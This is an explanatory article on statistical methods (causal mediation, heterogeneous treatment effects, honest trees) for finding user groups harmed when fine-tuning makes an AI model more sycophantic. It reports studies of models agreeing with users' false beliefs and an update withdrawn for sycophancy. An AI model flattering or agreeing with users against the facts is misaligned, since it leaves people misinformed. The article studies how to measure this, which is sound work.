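# Finding groups harmed through sycophancy or another behaviour when fine-tuning an AI model helps on average

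## The problem, and a worked example

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model that has already gone through a first, much larger round of training. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, that first round is pre-training on vast amounts of text, which produces a "base model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as training that model on specific datasets to improve its performance in the domains they cover. For instance, a general-purpose model might learn from a large set of radiological images. Many developers add preference alignment, in which human raters mark which of two responses they prefer and the model learns to produce more of the preferred kind. Developers usually judge the result by an average, such as the share of test questions the new version answers correctly or the mean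 outcome among its users.

Fine-tuning can make a model more or less sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses a user's claim, preference or view of themselves when it should correct, qualify or resist it. Confirming a true belief does not count. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three openly documented models, using three standard tests. Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the final model, the score rose in four of the nine comparisons and fell in the other five, with changes from −10.8 to +13.9 percentage points.

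The pressure towards agreement also varies by kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined which responses people preferred when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, people preferred the more validating response more often than the less validating one, by a margin of 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, the margin was −2.3 points. Preference data are only one input to a model, and a margin in the data may not carry over to the model's behaviour. Still, there is little reason to expect a fine-tuning change to raise sycophancy by the same amount for everyone.

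Fine-tuning can raise the average outcome while making the model more sycophantic, and the added sycophancy can harm some users more than the rest of the change helps them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. Scores on general capability tests mostly held steady, but errors rose by 11 points on questions in which the user stated a false belief. User ratings may not reveal the damage either. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Sycophantic replies left people surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, yet they rated those replies as better. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in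 ChatGPT, because of its sycophancy.

Two kinds of statistical methods can help find the users whom fine-tuning harms. Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a change into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, such as sycophancy, and the part that does not. Heterogeneous treatment effect analysis looks for groups in which an effect differs from the average. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fully applied both to a fine-tuned language model, so the evidence comes from separate studies, some of them from outside AI.

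### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let A be 0 for the old model and 1 for the fine-tuned model. Let M be 1 if the reply is sycophantic and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the user ends with the right answer and 0 if not. Statisticians call A the treatment, M the mediator and Y the outcome.

The mediator is the kind of reply a user gets, and it has two potential values for each user: M(0) with the old model and M(1) with the new one. Y(a, m) is the outcome the user would reach with model a and a reply of kind m. These values are called "potential outcomes" because they describe what would happen under each condition, whether or not it occurs. If nobody intervenes on the reply, the old model leads to Y(0, M(0)) and the new one to Y(1, M(1)). The difference between these two outcomes is the total effect of the change on that user.

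To split it, Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, use a third, in-between world. Here the user gets the new model, but the reply is sycophantic only if the old model's reply would have been. The outcome in that world is Y(1, M(0)). Adding and subtracting it gives

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

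total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

The direct effect is the change in a user's outcome from switching to the new model while keeping sycophancy at its old level. The indirect effect is the further change when sycophancy then moves to its new level. Suppose the old model would have corrected a user, but the new model agrees with them. The user would end up right if either model corrected them, but ends up wrong when the new model agrees. The direct effect is then 0, the indirect effect −1 and the total −1. The equation is plain arithmetic, so it holds for each user and therefore for the average over any set of users.

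The in-between world has a practical use. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. A manufacturer who hopes to remove the headaches wants to know the drug's direct effect, which is how well it would work if patients took only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. For a developer, the direct effect is the gain that would remain if the fine-tuned model were no more sycophantic than its predecessor.

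Each of these quantities can also be defined for a group. Ting and Linero (2023), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Mediation Effects with Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles*, write the group versions as averages over individuals who share a set of features. Here, those features have to be fixed before the treatment. We can use the group "users who state a false belief in their first message" because that message exists before either model answers it. We can't use "users who received a sycophantic reply" because changing the model changes who belongs to the group.

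### Two groups

A hypothetical service has two groups of users. Group B is the fifth of users who state a false belief when they ask a question, and group A is everyone else. Fine-tuning has made the model better at explaining things but also more sycophantic, slightly with group A and a great deal with group B.

| | Group A | Group B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 80% | 20% | 100% |
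| Sycophantic replies, old → new model | 10% → 12% | 20% → 60% | 12% → 21.6% |
| Right answers after a non-sycophantic reply, old → new | 70% → 78% | 60% → 68% | – |
| Right answers after a sycophantic reply, old → new | 50% → 58% | 30% → 38% | – |
| Right answers with the old model, Y(0, M(0)) | 68% | 54% | 65.2% |
| Right answers with the new model at the old level of sycophancy, Y(1, M(0)) | 76% | 62% | 73.2% |
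| Right answers with the new model, Y(1, M(1)) | 75.6% | 50% | 70.48% |
| Direct effect (points) | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Indirect effect (points) | −0.4 | −12 | −2.72 |
| Total effect (points) | +7.6 | −4 | +5.28 |

The sums for group B run as follows. With the old model, 80% of replies are not sycophantic and lead to a right answer 60% of the time, while 20% are sycophantic and do so 30% of the time: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54. Put in the new model's success rates but keep the old mix of replies, and the figure is 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 38 = 62. Let the mix move to the new model's and it drops to 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 38 = 50. So the group gains 8 points and then loses 12. (The middle step assumes that, within a group, the users who draw a sycophantic reply are otherwise like those who do not. With real data that is a demanding assumption.)

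A developer who looks only at the last column sees a rise of 5.28 points and has no reason to stop. With these effects, the average change stays positive until group B, the users who state a false belief, makes up about 65% of all users.

Breaking the results down further can also mislead if the developer picks the wrong variable. Suppose the developer sorts the conversations by whether the reply is sycophantic. Right answers are up 8 points in both groups after either kind of reply. Group B is still 4 points worse off overall, because so many of its conversations have shifted from non-sycophantic replies to sycophantic ones, after which right answers are less common.

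Estimating the overall indirect effect carries a similar risk. An older method multiplies the effect of the treatment on the mediator by the effect of the mediator on the outcome. In the example, sycophancy rises by 9.6 points on average, and a sycophantic reply lowers the chance of a right answer by 22 points on average, which gives a loss of about 2.1 points. The true loss is 2.72 points. Nguyen and colleagues note that the method requires one of the two effects to be the same for everyone, or the two to be independent of each other. Neither holds here, because both effects are large in group B. The product of averages understates the loss when fine-tuning adds the most sycophancy where sycophancy does the most damage.

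The in-between world could instead combine the old model with the new level of sycophancy, Y(0, M(1)). This choice doesn't change the table, but it often will change results elsewhere. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that an indirect effect with the treatment held at 0 must be added to a direct effect measured at the new level of sycophancy, not to the usual direct effect, to give the total. In the example, both routes give an indirect effect of −12 and a direct effect of +8 for group B, because a sycophantic reply lowers the share who end up right by 30 points under either model. Suppose instead that the new model's sycophantic replies were more persuasive, and only 28% of the group ended up right after one. The total would be −10. Using Y(1, M(0)) splits it into +6 direct and −16 indirect, while using Y(0, M(1)) splits it into +2 direct and −12 indirect. Both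 splits are valid. Nguyen and colleagues recommend the version with Y(1, M(0)) to a researcher who takes a direct effect for granted and asks whether the mediator adds anything, as a developer worried about sycophancy usually does.

### What "harmed" can mean

In the simplest sense, a group is harmed if the total effect of fine-tuning on it is negative. Group B is harmed in this sense because its share of right answers falls from 54% to 50%. This matters when the developer is deciding whether to release the new model to everyone or keep some users or some kinds of prompt on the old one. For that decision, the developer needs only the total effect in each group, not a mediator.

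A group can also gain overall while sycophancy takes back part of the gain. Group A is a mild case, with a total effect of +7.6 that includes −0.4 from sycophancy. Group B would be a sharper case if its sycophantic replies rose to 40% instead of 60%. The total effect would then be +2 and the indirect effect −6, and comparing totals would not flag the group. Statisticians call this pattern inconsistent mediation. Rudolph and Díaz (2021), in *When the ends don't justify the means*, built a method for finding such groups, and they are careful to call the result descriptive. Being in a flagged group is not in itself a reason to go without the treatment, since the total effect may well be positive. Keeping group A on the old model, for example, would avoid the 0.4-point loss from sycophancy but forgo the 7.6-point overall gain.

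A developer can still use the indirect effect to see where further training might help. In the original example, leaving group B on the old model raises the overall gain from 5.28 points to 6.08. Returning sycophancy to its old level in both groups would raise it to 8, and group B would gain 8 points instead of losing 4. The overall gain of 8 points is an upper limit because it assumes that a developer can remove the added sycophancy without changing anything else, and Nguyen and colleagues doubt that real modifications ever achieve this. If the training that improved the explanations also produced the sycophancy, removing the sycophancy may also remove part of the direct gain.

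Finally, individuals can lose inside a group that gains. In a toy example from Nguyen and colleagues, eight students take a college-preparation course and their readiness rises by an average of 1.625 points on a ten-point scale, but two of them drop by a point. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the share of people made worse off the "fraction negatively affected". Here it is the share of users who would have ended up right with the old model but end up wrong with the new one. Except in degenerate cases, no experiment of any size can determine this share exactly, because nobody observes the same person's outcome under both conditions. If half the users click on a link under version A of a website and half under version B, the change may have affected no one, or it may have made every clicker stop and every non-clicker start.

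Experiments do set limits on the share of users who lose, and Kallus derives the tightest ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, the share who lose in a group is at least the group's net loss, or zero if it has none. It is at most the share who were right before or the share who are wrong now, whichever is smaller. The share is between 0 and 24.4% in group A, between 4% and 50% in group B, and between 0.8% and 29.5% over all users. If the developer had not separated the groups, the lower limit over all users would have been zero, while the upper limit here would have been the same.

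A developer needs this number, or bounds on it, before telling users that an update harms nobody, and perhaps when deciding whether to let people keep the old version. The number is much less useful for choosing between models, because some of the users harmed in group A may share no trait that anyone could record beforehand. In that case, no rule for assigning models could spare them.

### Prompts and users

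How much of this a developer can observe depends on the units. If the units are prompts, the developer can run both the old and the new model on every prompt, which is called paired evaluation, and record both M(0) and M(1). The developer can also record the outcome under both models if it is a property of the reply, such as whether the reply is correct.

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, deal with this by giving the two models being compared the same random numbers, so that the runs differ only in the model. On standard tests, this method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. They expect it to help most when the models are similar, for instance when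 one is a fine-tuned version of the other.

Using the same random numbers for both models doesn't change either model's average, only which replies are compared with each other. This matters little for the total effect but can considerably change the count of prompts that got worse. Suppose two identical copies of a model answer every prompt correctly 70% of the time. With separate random draws, the first copy will be right and the second wrong on about 21% of prompts, so the second will seem worse on those prompts. With shared draws, this never happens. A count from single runs therefore partly reflects how the evaluator paired them. It is safer to sample each prompt many times and compare the success rates, which nobody can do with a person.

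In an ordinary A/B test, a company randomly assigns each person to the old or the new model, so it observes only one outcome per person and, as Ting and Linero point out, only one of M(0) and M(1). Pearl similarly observed that matching each patient's mediator to its untreated level would require testing the same patients twice, which is rarely feasible. A user who tries both models also brings what they discussed with the first to their conversation with the second.

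The worked example measures an outcome for users. Replaying group B's messages through both models would show sycophantic replies rising from 20% to 60%, but not how many people believed them. The 68% and 38% would have to come from a study with human participants or from an assumption about how people respond. The result also depends on the mix of prompts. If nobody in the test set stated a false belief, the measured benefit of the new model would be 7.6 points, with almost no sign of the problem.

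Even with prompts as units, running both models directly gives only two of the three quantities in the decomposition. The old model's run gives Y(0, M(0)), and the new model's run gives Y(1, M(1)). When the two models differ in sycophancy on a prompt, neither run gives Y(1, M(0)), the new model's result at the old model's level of sycophancy. A developer can only obtain it by making assumptions or by intervening on the sycophancy itself.

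## Theory: the assumptions that identify an effect through a mediator

The missing term in the decomposition is the average of Y(1, M(0)), which records of ordinary use don't provide. For a user of the new model, the recorded outcome equals Y(1, M(0)) if the old model would have given the same kind of reply, but nobody can tell which users those are. For everyone else, Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome of a situation that never occurred.

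Assumptions can fill the gap by relating this average to quantities a developer can measure. Statisticians say data "identify" an effect if, under stated assumptions, an unlimited amount of such data would leave only one possible value for it. Without identification, a larger sample makes a wrong estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

### The assumptions and the mediation formula

Let X be the features a developer records before either model replies, such as the topic, the difficulty of the question and whether the user states a false belief.

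The first assumption, consistency, links potential outcomes to data. If a user gets model a, the recorded reply is M(a), and if that reply is of kind m, the recorded outcome is Y(a, m). A sycophantic reply must therefore have the same effect however it came about. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, note that the assumption fails if people respond differently to a mediator value that someone assigned than to the same value when it arises naturally. A label as broad as "sycophantic" makes failure more likely because it covers both empty praise and agreement with a false date, and only the second is likely to leave the user with a wrong answer. Ting and Linero point out that the notation also implies that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which model other people get. This would fail if colleagues compared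 their answers.

Sequential ignorability has two halves. With ⊥ for "is independent of", Imai and colleagues write them as

{Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A, given X

Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a), given A = a and X

for any models a and a′ and any kind of reply m. The first half means that, among users with the same features, those who got the new model would respond to either model just as those who got the old one would. The second half means that, among users with the same features and the same model, those who drew a sycophantic reply have the same potential outcomes on average as those who did not. It is as if a coin had decided whom the model flattered.

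Finally, positivity requires that users with any given features have some chance of getting either model, and some chance of getting each relevant kind of reply from it.

Together these assumptions lead to a formula. For users who share the features x,

E[Y(1, M(0)) | x] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, x] × P(M(0) = m | x)

This line only sorts users by the reply the old model would have given them. The first half of sequential ignorability turns the last factor into P(M = m | A = 0, x), the share of users of the old model who got that kind of reply. The other factor takes more work. With help from the first half, the second half lets us drop the condition M(0) = m, because what users would achieve with the new model and reply m no longer depends on how the old model would have answered them. The second half then lets us learn this outcome from the users of the new model who actually received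 reply m, and consistency replaces Y(1, m) with the outcome on their record. The result is the mediation formula:

E[Y(1, M(0)) | x] = Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m, x] × P(M = m | A = 0, x)

The formula averages the new model's success rates, weighted by the old model's mix of replies. In the worked example, this gave 62% for group B, the users who state a false belief. If X contains more than the variable that defines the group, the analyst applies the formula to each combination of features and averages the results over the combinations found in the group.

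### Why randomising the model is not enough

If a developer assigns models to users at random, the first half of sequential ignorability holds, and so does positivity for the model. Both also hold in a paired evaluation, because every prompt goes through both models. These two conditions and consistency are enough to identify the total effect in each group.

Random assignment does not guarantee the second half. Once a user has been given a model, its reply depends on what the user writes, and users who write differently may also differ in how likely they are to reach the right answer. Imai and colleagues observe that researchers most often apply mediation analysis to this kind of experiment, in which the treatment is randomised but the mediator is not.

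If the experiment also assigns the kind of reply at random, it no longer shows how the treatment affects this mediator, as Miles (2022) points out in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*. A second experiment can measure that effect. In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) used two experiments to study how far a political candidate's race affects votes through voters' beliefs about the candidate's party. One randomised both race and party and recorded votes. The other showed separate respondents profiles without a party and asked them to guess it.

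The formula also requires cross-world independence, which even two such experiments cannot establish. This condition means that Y(1, m), an outcome with the new model, is independent of M(0), a reply from the old one. Suppose the old model tended to flatter users who sound certain, and these users are also the quickest to believe a flattering reply. An experiment with random replies would measure the average damage from sycophancy, but not the damage to the users whom the old model would have flattered. Fu (2024), in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, explains that no experimental design can guarantee the condition, because the same person cannot both take and not take the treatment. Miles adds that no data can refute it.

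Y(1, M(0)) is easier to observe for prompts than for people. A developer can record the old model's reply to a prompt, then make the new model's reply to the same prompt equally sycophantic. This gives Y(1, M(0)) directly if imposed sycophancy has the same effect as sycophancy that arises on its own.

The second half is also easier to satisfy with language models, because a model responds only to its input. A user's character can therefore affect sycophancy only through what that input contains. If X held the entire input, the remaining variation in sycophancy would come from the random choice of words, which is unrelated to the user. Only other features of the same reply could then confound the comparison.

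This approach requires positivity, meaning that treatment and features together must not fully determine the mediator (Farbmacher, Huber and colleagues, 2020, *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning*). Otherwise, there are no cases with the same treatment and features but different mediator values to compare. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) notes that developers can make a language model's output deterministic by setting its "temperature", which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. The same input then always gets the same kind of reply. Even at higher temperatures, most real inputs occur only once. Analysts therefore have to use coarser features, such as difficulty, and argue that these capture everything that matters.

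### A hidden difference between easy and hard prompts

Suppose half of group B's prompts are easy and half are hard. The new model is more often sycophantic on the hard ones, but its sycophancy has no effect on whether users end up right.

| New model, group B | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Sycophantic replies | 30% | 90% | 60% |
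| Right answers after a non-sycophantic reply | 74% | 26% | 68% |
| Right answers after a sycophantic reply | 74% | 26% | 38% |
| Right answers overall | 74% | 26% | 50% |

The last column matches the figures for group B in the original example. Of every 100 conversations, 40 contain a non-sycophantic reply, and 35 of those concern easy prompts, so their success rate is (35 × 74 + 5 × 26) / 40 = 68%. The other 60 contain a sycophantic reply, and 45 of those concern hard prompts, so their success rate is (15 × 74 + 45 × 26) / 60 = 38%.

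A developer who has not recorded difficulty still gets 62% from the mediation formula, which implies an indirect effect of −12 points and a direct effect of +8. In fact, 50% of users would still be right if the new model had the old level of sycophancy, so the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is −4.

The old model's figures can fit this story too. Suppose it was sycophantic on 40% of hard prompts and no easy ones, and that 30% of users ended up right on hard prompts and 78% on easy ones. This gives the original 20% rate of sycophancy, success rates of 30% after sycophantic replies and 60% after other replies, and 54% overall. In this story, fine-tuning made users' results 4 points worse on both kinds of prompt. A developer who trained away the added sycophancy would expect to gain 12 points but would gain nothing. The total effect is −4 points in both stories, so the developer would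 be right that the group is worse off but would misidentify the cause.

Recording the difficulty of each prompt corrects the error. The formula then gives 74% for easy prompts and 26% for hard ones, whatever the old model's mix of replies. The average is 50%, so the estimated indirect effect is 0. A crude measure of difficulty would remove only part of the error. Confounding can also hide a real loss. If the new model flattered users mainly on easy questions, which they tend to get right anyway, sycophantic replies would look less harmful than they are.

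Fu proposes comparing groups to avoid needing the second half of sequential ignorability. The slope of the groups' total effects against the changes in their mediator measures the mediator's effect. In the worked example, sycophancy rose by 2 points in group A and 40 in group B, while the total effects were +7.6 and −4. The slope is about −0.31, which implies an indirect effect of about −12 points in group B. Confounding between the mediator and the outcome does not bias this estimate, but the method assumes that the direct effect is unrelated to how far the mediator moved. In the version with easy and hard prompts, if group A is unchanged, the direct effect is +8 in group A and −4 in group B. The assumption is then false, and the method is wrong in the same way as the formula.

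Recording each prompt's difficulty also makes positivity harder to satisfy. If 1,000 members of group B use the new model, only 50 of them ask a hard question and get a non-sycophantic reply. The estimate uses the old model's mix of replies, which gives non-sycophantic replies 60% of the weight among hard prompts, so it depends heavily on those 50 people. If the new model had been sycophantic on every hard prompt, there would be no one from whom to estimate the outcome of a non-sycophantic reply to a hard prompt.

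*The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes groups that lack a kind of reply only by chance from groups in which that reply is impossible. An analyst may extrapolate from similar groups if the reply is missing by chance. If it is impossible, no statistical procedure can help, and the analyst has to study a different population or a different effect.

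Chatton and colleagues also offer an algorithm that splits the data into subgroups and flags those in which a treatment or mediator value is too rare. They tried it on data from 6,224 students, with childhood exposure to violence as the treatment and religious involvement as the mediator. The algorithm flagged no subgroups for the treatment, but it flagged 14 with too few students at the highest level of religious involvement, 13 of them among students exposed to violence. A developer can expect a similar problem, because the groups in which fine-tuning adds the most sycophancy will probably have the fewest non-sycophantic replies to study.

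### When fine-tuning changes more than sycophancy

Difficulty is a property of the prompt, so a developer can record it before either model answers. But fine-tuning may also change the length of replies, how much the model hedges, or what it knows. Such a variable, L, is a post-treatment confounder if it affects both sycophancy and the outcome. Knowledge could easily be one, because a model that doesn't know an answer may be more likely to go along with the user, and its users are more likely to end up wrong whether or not it does.

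If the analyst leaves L out, it distorts the comparison just as difficulty did. But L cannot simply join X, because fine-tuning itself changes L, and part of the effect of fine-tuning runs through it. Imai and colleagues cite a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) that ignorability given both X and L is not enough. Without a further assumption, data cannot identify the direct and indirect effects defined so far, even if the analyst has measured L perfectly. (Statisticians call these effects "natural", because the mediator takes the value it would naturally have under one of the treatments.)

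The trouble is that Y(1, M(0)) depends on two versions of L, because the new model's knowledge affects the outcome and the old model's knowledge affects M(0). In a separate example, each model knows the answer to half of the prompts.

| | Model knows the answer | Model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies, old model | 10% | 50% |
| Sycophantic replies, new model | 40% | 80% |
| Right answers after a non-sycophantic reply, new model | 90% | 30% |
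| Right answers after a sycophantic reply, new model | 30% | 30% |

With the new model, 48% of users end up right. If both models know the same answers, 57% would end up right at the old model's level of sycophancy, so the indirect effect is −9 points. Suppose instead that fine-tuning taught the model everything it had not known and erased everything it had known. The old model would then have been sycophantic on half of the prompts that the new one can answer, so only 45% would end up right and the indirect effect would be +3 points. If each user talks to only one of the models, the data look the same in both cases.

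The two cases would agree if a sycophantic reply harmed the user equally whether or not the model knew the answer. Miles lists this lack of interaction among the conditions that restore identification. The condition is hard to believe here, because a sycophantic reply does the most harm when the model knew the right answer.

Paired evaluation is a better solution for prompts, because a developer can test what both models know about each prompt and see directly which case applies. This is not possible with users who interact with only one model.

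Length and hedging can also be mediators, and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) describes the same obstacle when an earlier mediator confounds a later one. A developer can avoid it by treating knowledge, length, hedging and sycophancy as a single joint mediator. The analysis then shows the effect through all four together, but not how much of it is due to sycophancy.

### Interventional effects and the case against them

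Many analysts change the question instead. They replace each user's own M(0) with G(0), a random draw from the replies that the old model gives to users with the same features X. G(1) is the same kind of draw for the new model. The interventional indirect effect is then

E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

Rudolph and Díaz use this version to search for groups with harmful indirect effects, because it allows for post-treatment confounders. The mediator only has to be ignorable given the model, X and L together. The analyst averages the new model's success rates over its distribution of L, once with each model's mix of replies, and compares the two averages.

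In the knowledge example, the new model is sycophantic 60% of the time and the old one 30%. If the new model's replies were sycophantic 60% of the time regardless of what it knew, 42% of users would end up right. At 30%, 51% would. The interventional indirect effect is therefore −9 points, whether or not the two models know the same things. The natural indirect effect is also −9 points in the case where they do, but it is positive in the case where they don't.

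Miles objects that an indirect effect should be zero when the treatment affects nobody through the mediator, but the interventional effect may not be. Suppose half of the users in a group look up every answer and the other half believe whatever they read. All of them end up right unless a sycophantic reply misleads a believer. The old model was never sycophantic. The new one is sycophantic to every user who checks and to none of the believers, so its sycophancy harms no one. But G(1) assigns sycophancy at random within the group, so half of the believers get a sycophantic reply and end up wrong, and the interventional indirect effect is −25 points. In Miles's own counterexample, which includes a post-treatment confounder, the effect can also come arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction. A developer using this method could therefore flag a group in which sycophancy harmed nobody.

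VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2017), whom Miles quotes, had already argued that this case would arise only in "extremely unusual settings". It requires that the people whose mediator changes be entirely different from those for whom the mediator affects the outcome. Miles answers that anyone who relies on this argument has to add the assumption that the case does not arise. Even under that assumption, the interventional effect can have the wrong sign when every individual effect has the same sign.

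The gap is also not confined to extreme cases. Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, found large differences, including reversals of sign, in simulations with simple equations. For a randomised treatment and a yes-or-no mediator, with no features in X, they show that

natural − interventional indirect effect = Cov(M(1) − M(0), Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0))

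The right-hand side is the covariance, across users, between the change in a user's reply and the effect of a sycophantic reply on that user. In the second case of the knowledge example, it equals 12 points, the difference between +3 and −9.

The choice of X matters in the worked example. If the developer drew replies from all users regardless of group, the interventional effect would equal the misleading product of averages, about −2.1 points instead of −2.72. Drawing replies within each group removes the difference. Good features in X therefore make the objection less serious, although an unrecorded trait could still matter.

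Yu and colleagues also provide a partial test of whether interventional direct and indirect effects equal their natural counterparts. The interventional effects do not generally add up to the total effect, and analysts can estimate the difference even when there is a post-treatment confounder. If the sum differs from the total, at least one of the two effects must differ from its natural counterpart. A sum that matches the total does not show that both are equal to their counterparts, because two differences can cancel out. Using data from an American trial of housing vouchers, Yu and colleagues estimated a total effect of 0.084 on a mental-health score but an interventional sum of 0.002, though they offer these numbers only as an illustration.

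*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) accepts Miles's objection and, as a replacement, proposes effects based on a different kind of intervention. The separable indirect effect is another alternative, which splits the treatment into components that act separately on the mediator and the outcome. According to *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025), separable and interventional effects pass this kind of test only when the data identify them as equal to the natural effect.

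A better defence of interventional effects is that they are useful in practice. Miles accepts that they compare two policies for setting the mediator, and Nguyen and colleagues note that they have meaning only for groups, not individuals. A developer may well want to know what would happen if the new model were sycophantic as often as the old one on prompts of a certain kind, with chance deciding which replies were sycophantic. An interventional effect measures this, but it doesn't show that sycophancy harmed the users in the group.

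### How much confounding would overturn the result

A developer who cannot rule out a hidden variable such as difficulty can ask how strong it would have to be to account for the whole estimated indirect effect. Imai and colleagues fit one linear equation for the mediator and one for the outcome, and let ρ be the correlation between the two equations' error terms. Sequential ignorability implies ρ = 0. The developer recalculates the indirect effect for other values of ρ and finds the value at which the effect is zero.

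For group B's conversations with the new model, with yes and no coded as 1 and 0, the method gives an effect of −12 points at ρ = 0, about −8 at ρ = −0.1 and about −4 at ρ = −0.2. The effect reaches zero at about ρ = −0.29 and is positive when ρ is more negative than that.

Imai and colleagues make ρ easier to judge by expressing it in terms of the strength of a single unmeasured confounder. The square of ρ equals the share of the mediator's leftover variance that the confounder explains, multiplied by the share it explains of the outcome's. In the example, difficulty explains 37.5% of the variance in sycophancy and 23% of the variance in right answers. The product is about 0.086, the square of 0.29, so difficulty is exactly strong enough to account for the whole apparent effect. A confounder that explained less than 8.6% of the variance in either one could not account for the whole effect,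 even if it explained all of the variance in the other.

The likely direction of confounding also matters. Hard questions make the new model more sycophantic and users less often right, so ρ is negative and the true loss is smaller than it looks. Imai and colleagues found a more reassuring pattern in an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public-order version seemed to reduce tolerance for the Klan by making public order feel more important. This indirect effect would keep its sign unless ρ fell below −0.68. The most obvious confounder, political conservatism, would probably make ρ positive, so the true effect would be stronger than the estimate.

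A sensitivity analysis cannot show which value of ρ is right. Imai and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, the data are compatible with any value between −1 and 1. Their method also covers only confounders that precede the treatment, so it would help with confounding by difficulty but not by changes that fine-tuning made to the model's knowledge.

The table sets out what each assumption demands of a study of sycophancy.

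| Assumption | What would break it here | Design that secures it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Imposed sycophancy affects users differently from spontaneous sycophancy, or one label covers both harmless praise and false agreement | None fully; a narrow definition of sycophancy helps |
| No influence between users | Colleagues on different models compare answers | Tests on separate prompts, or random assignment of whole teams |
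| First half of sequential ignorability | Keen users choose the new model themselves | Random assignment of users, or paired evaluation of prompts |
| Second half, within one model | Hard questions draw more sycophancy and more wrong answers | Random assignment of the kind of reply, as in one of the experiments by Aklin and colleagues |
| Second half, across models | Users whom the old model would have flattered are easier to mislead | None for users; for prompts, matching the new model's sycophancy to the old model's recorded reply |
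| No post-treatment confounder | Fine-tuning changes knowledge, length or hedging, which affect both sycophancy and the outcome | None for users; for prompts, the same matching |
| Positivity for the model | Some customers can use only one version | Random assignment of users, or paired evaluation of prompts |
| Positivity for the mediator | The new model never corrects certain users | Random assignment of the kind of reply |

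## Theory: searching for groups with a negative total effect

Most of these assumptions concern the mediator, and a search for harmed groups can do without them. Let Y(1) be a user's outcome with the new model and Y(0) the outcome with the old one, whatever kind of reply each gives. The conditional average treatment effect is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

τ(x) is the average total effect among users with features x. A randomised experiment or a paired evaluation can identify it. In the worked example, τ is +7.6 points in group A and −4 points in group B, the users who state a false belief. A feature that τ varies with is called an effect modifier.

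If the developer already suspects a particular feature, a single regression will do. With X equal to 1 for group B and 0 for group A,

E[Y] = β₀ + γ₀A + β₁X + γ₁AX

In the example γ₀ is +7.6 points and γ₁, the interaction, is −11.6, so the effect in group B is their sum, −4. *Bayesian analysis of heterogeneous treatment effects for patient-centered outcomes research* describes the standard test of whether γ₁ is zero. A non-zero γ₁ means that the groups respond differently, but not necessarily that either is harmed. If group B had gained 1 point, γ₁ would still have been −6.6. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against the common shortcut of concluding that effects differ because one group's effect is significant and another's is not. Tests within small groups have little power, so an effect may be present in both.

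### Why the groups must be fixed before treatment

*Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) defines groups using only features that the treatment cannot have changed. A developer running a paired evaluation may be tempted to break this rule, because they can see every reply and could group the prompts by how sycophantic the new model was.

Suppose the developer runs each model once on group A's prompts, that all these prompts are alike, and that the outcome is whether the reply leads to a right answer. The new model is sycophantic on 12% of the prompts. On those, its success rate is 58%, against 68% for the old model, an apparent loss of 10 points. On the other 88%, its success rate is 78%, against 68% for the old model, a gain of 10 points. No prompt in group A is harmed, because the prompts are all alike and the new model does better on average.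 If the developer ran both models again on the 12%, the new model would be sycophantic on only about 12% of those prompts, and the average effect would be +7.6 points. The apparent loss arises because the grouping separates the new model's worse replies from its better ones but leaves the old model's replies mixed.

A developer can still test whether fine-tuning worsens outcomes on prompts that tend to draw sycophancy. For a given model, that tendency is a fixed property of the prompt. The developer can predict it from the text, or measure it in one set of runs and measure outcomes in another.

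### An honest tree, step by step

When nobody knows which features matter, an algorithm can search for them. A tree divides users by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, and the final groups are its leaves. Ordinary trees choose questions that predict the outcome. Athey and Imbens choose questions that separate treatment effects:

1. Split the users at random into a training half and an estimation half, each with users of both models.
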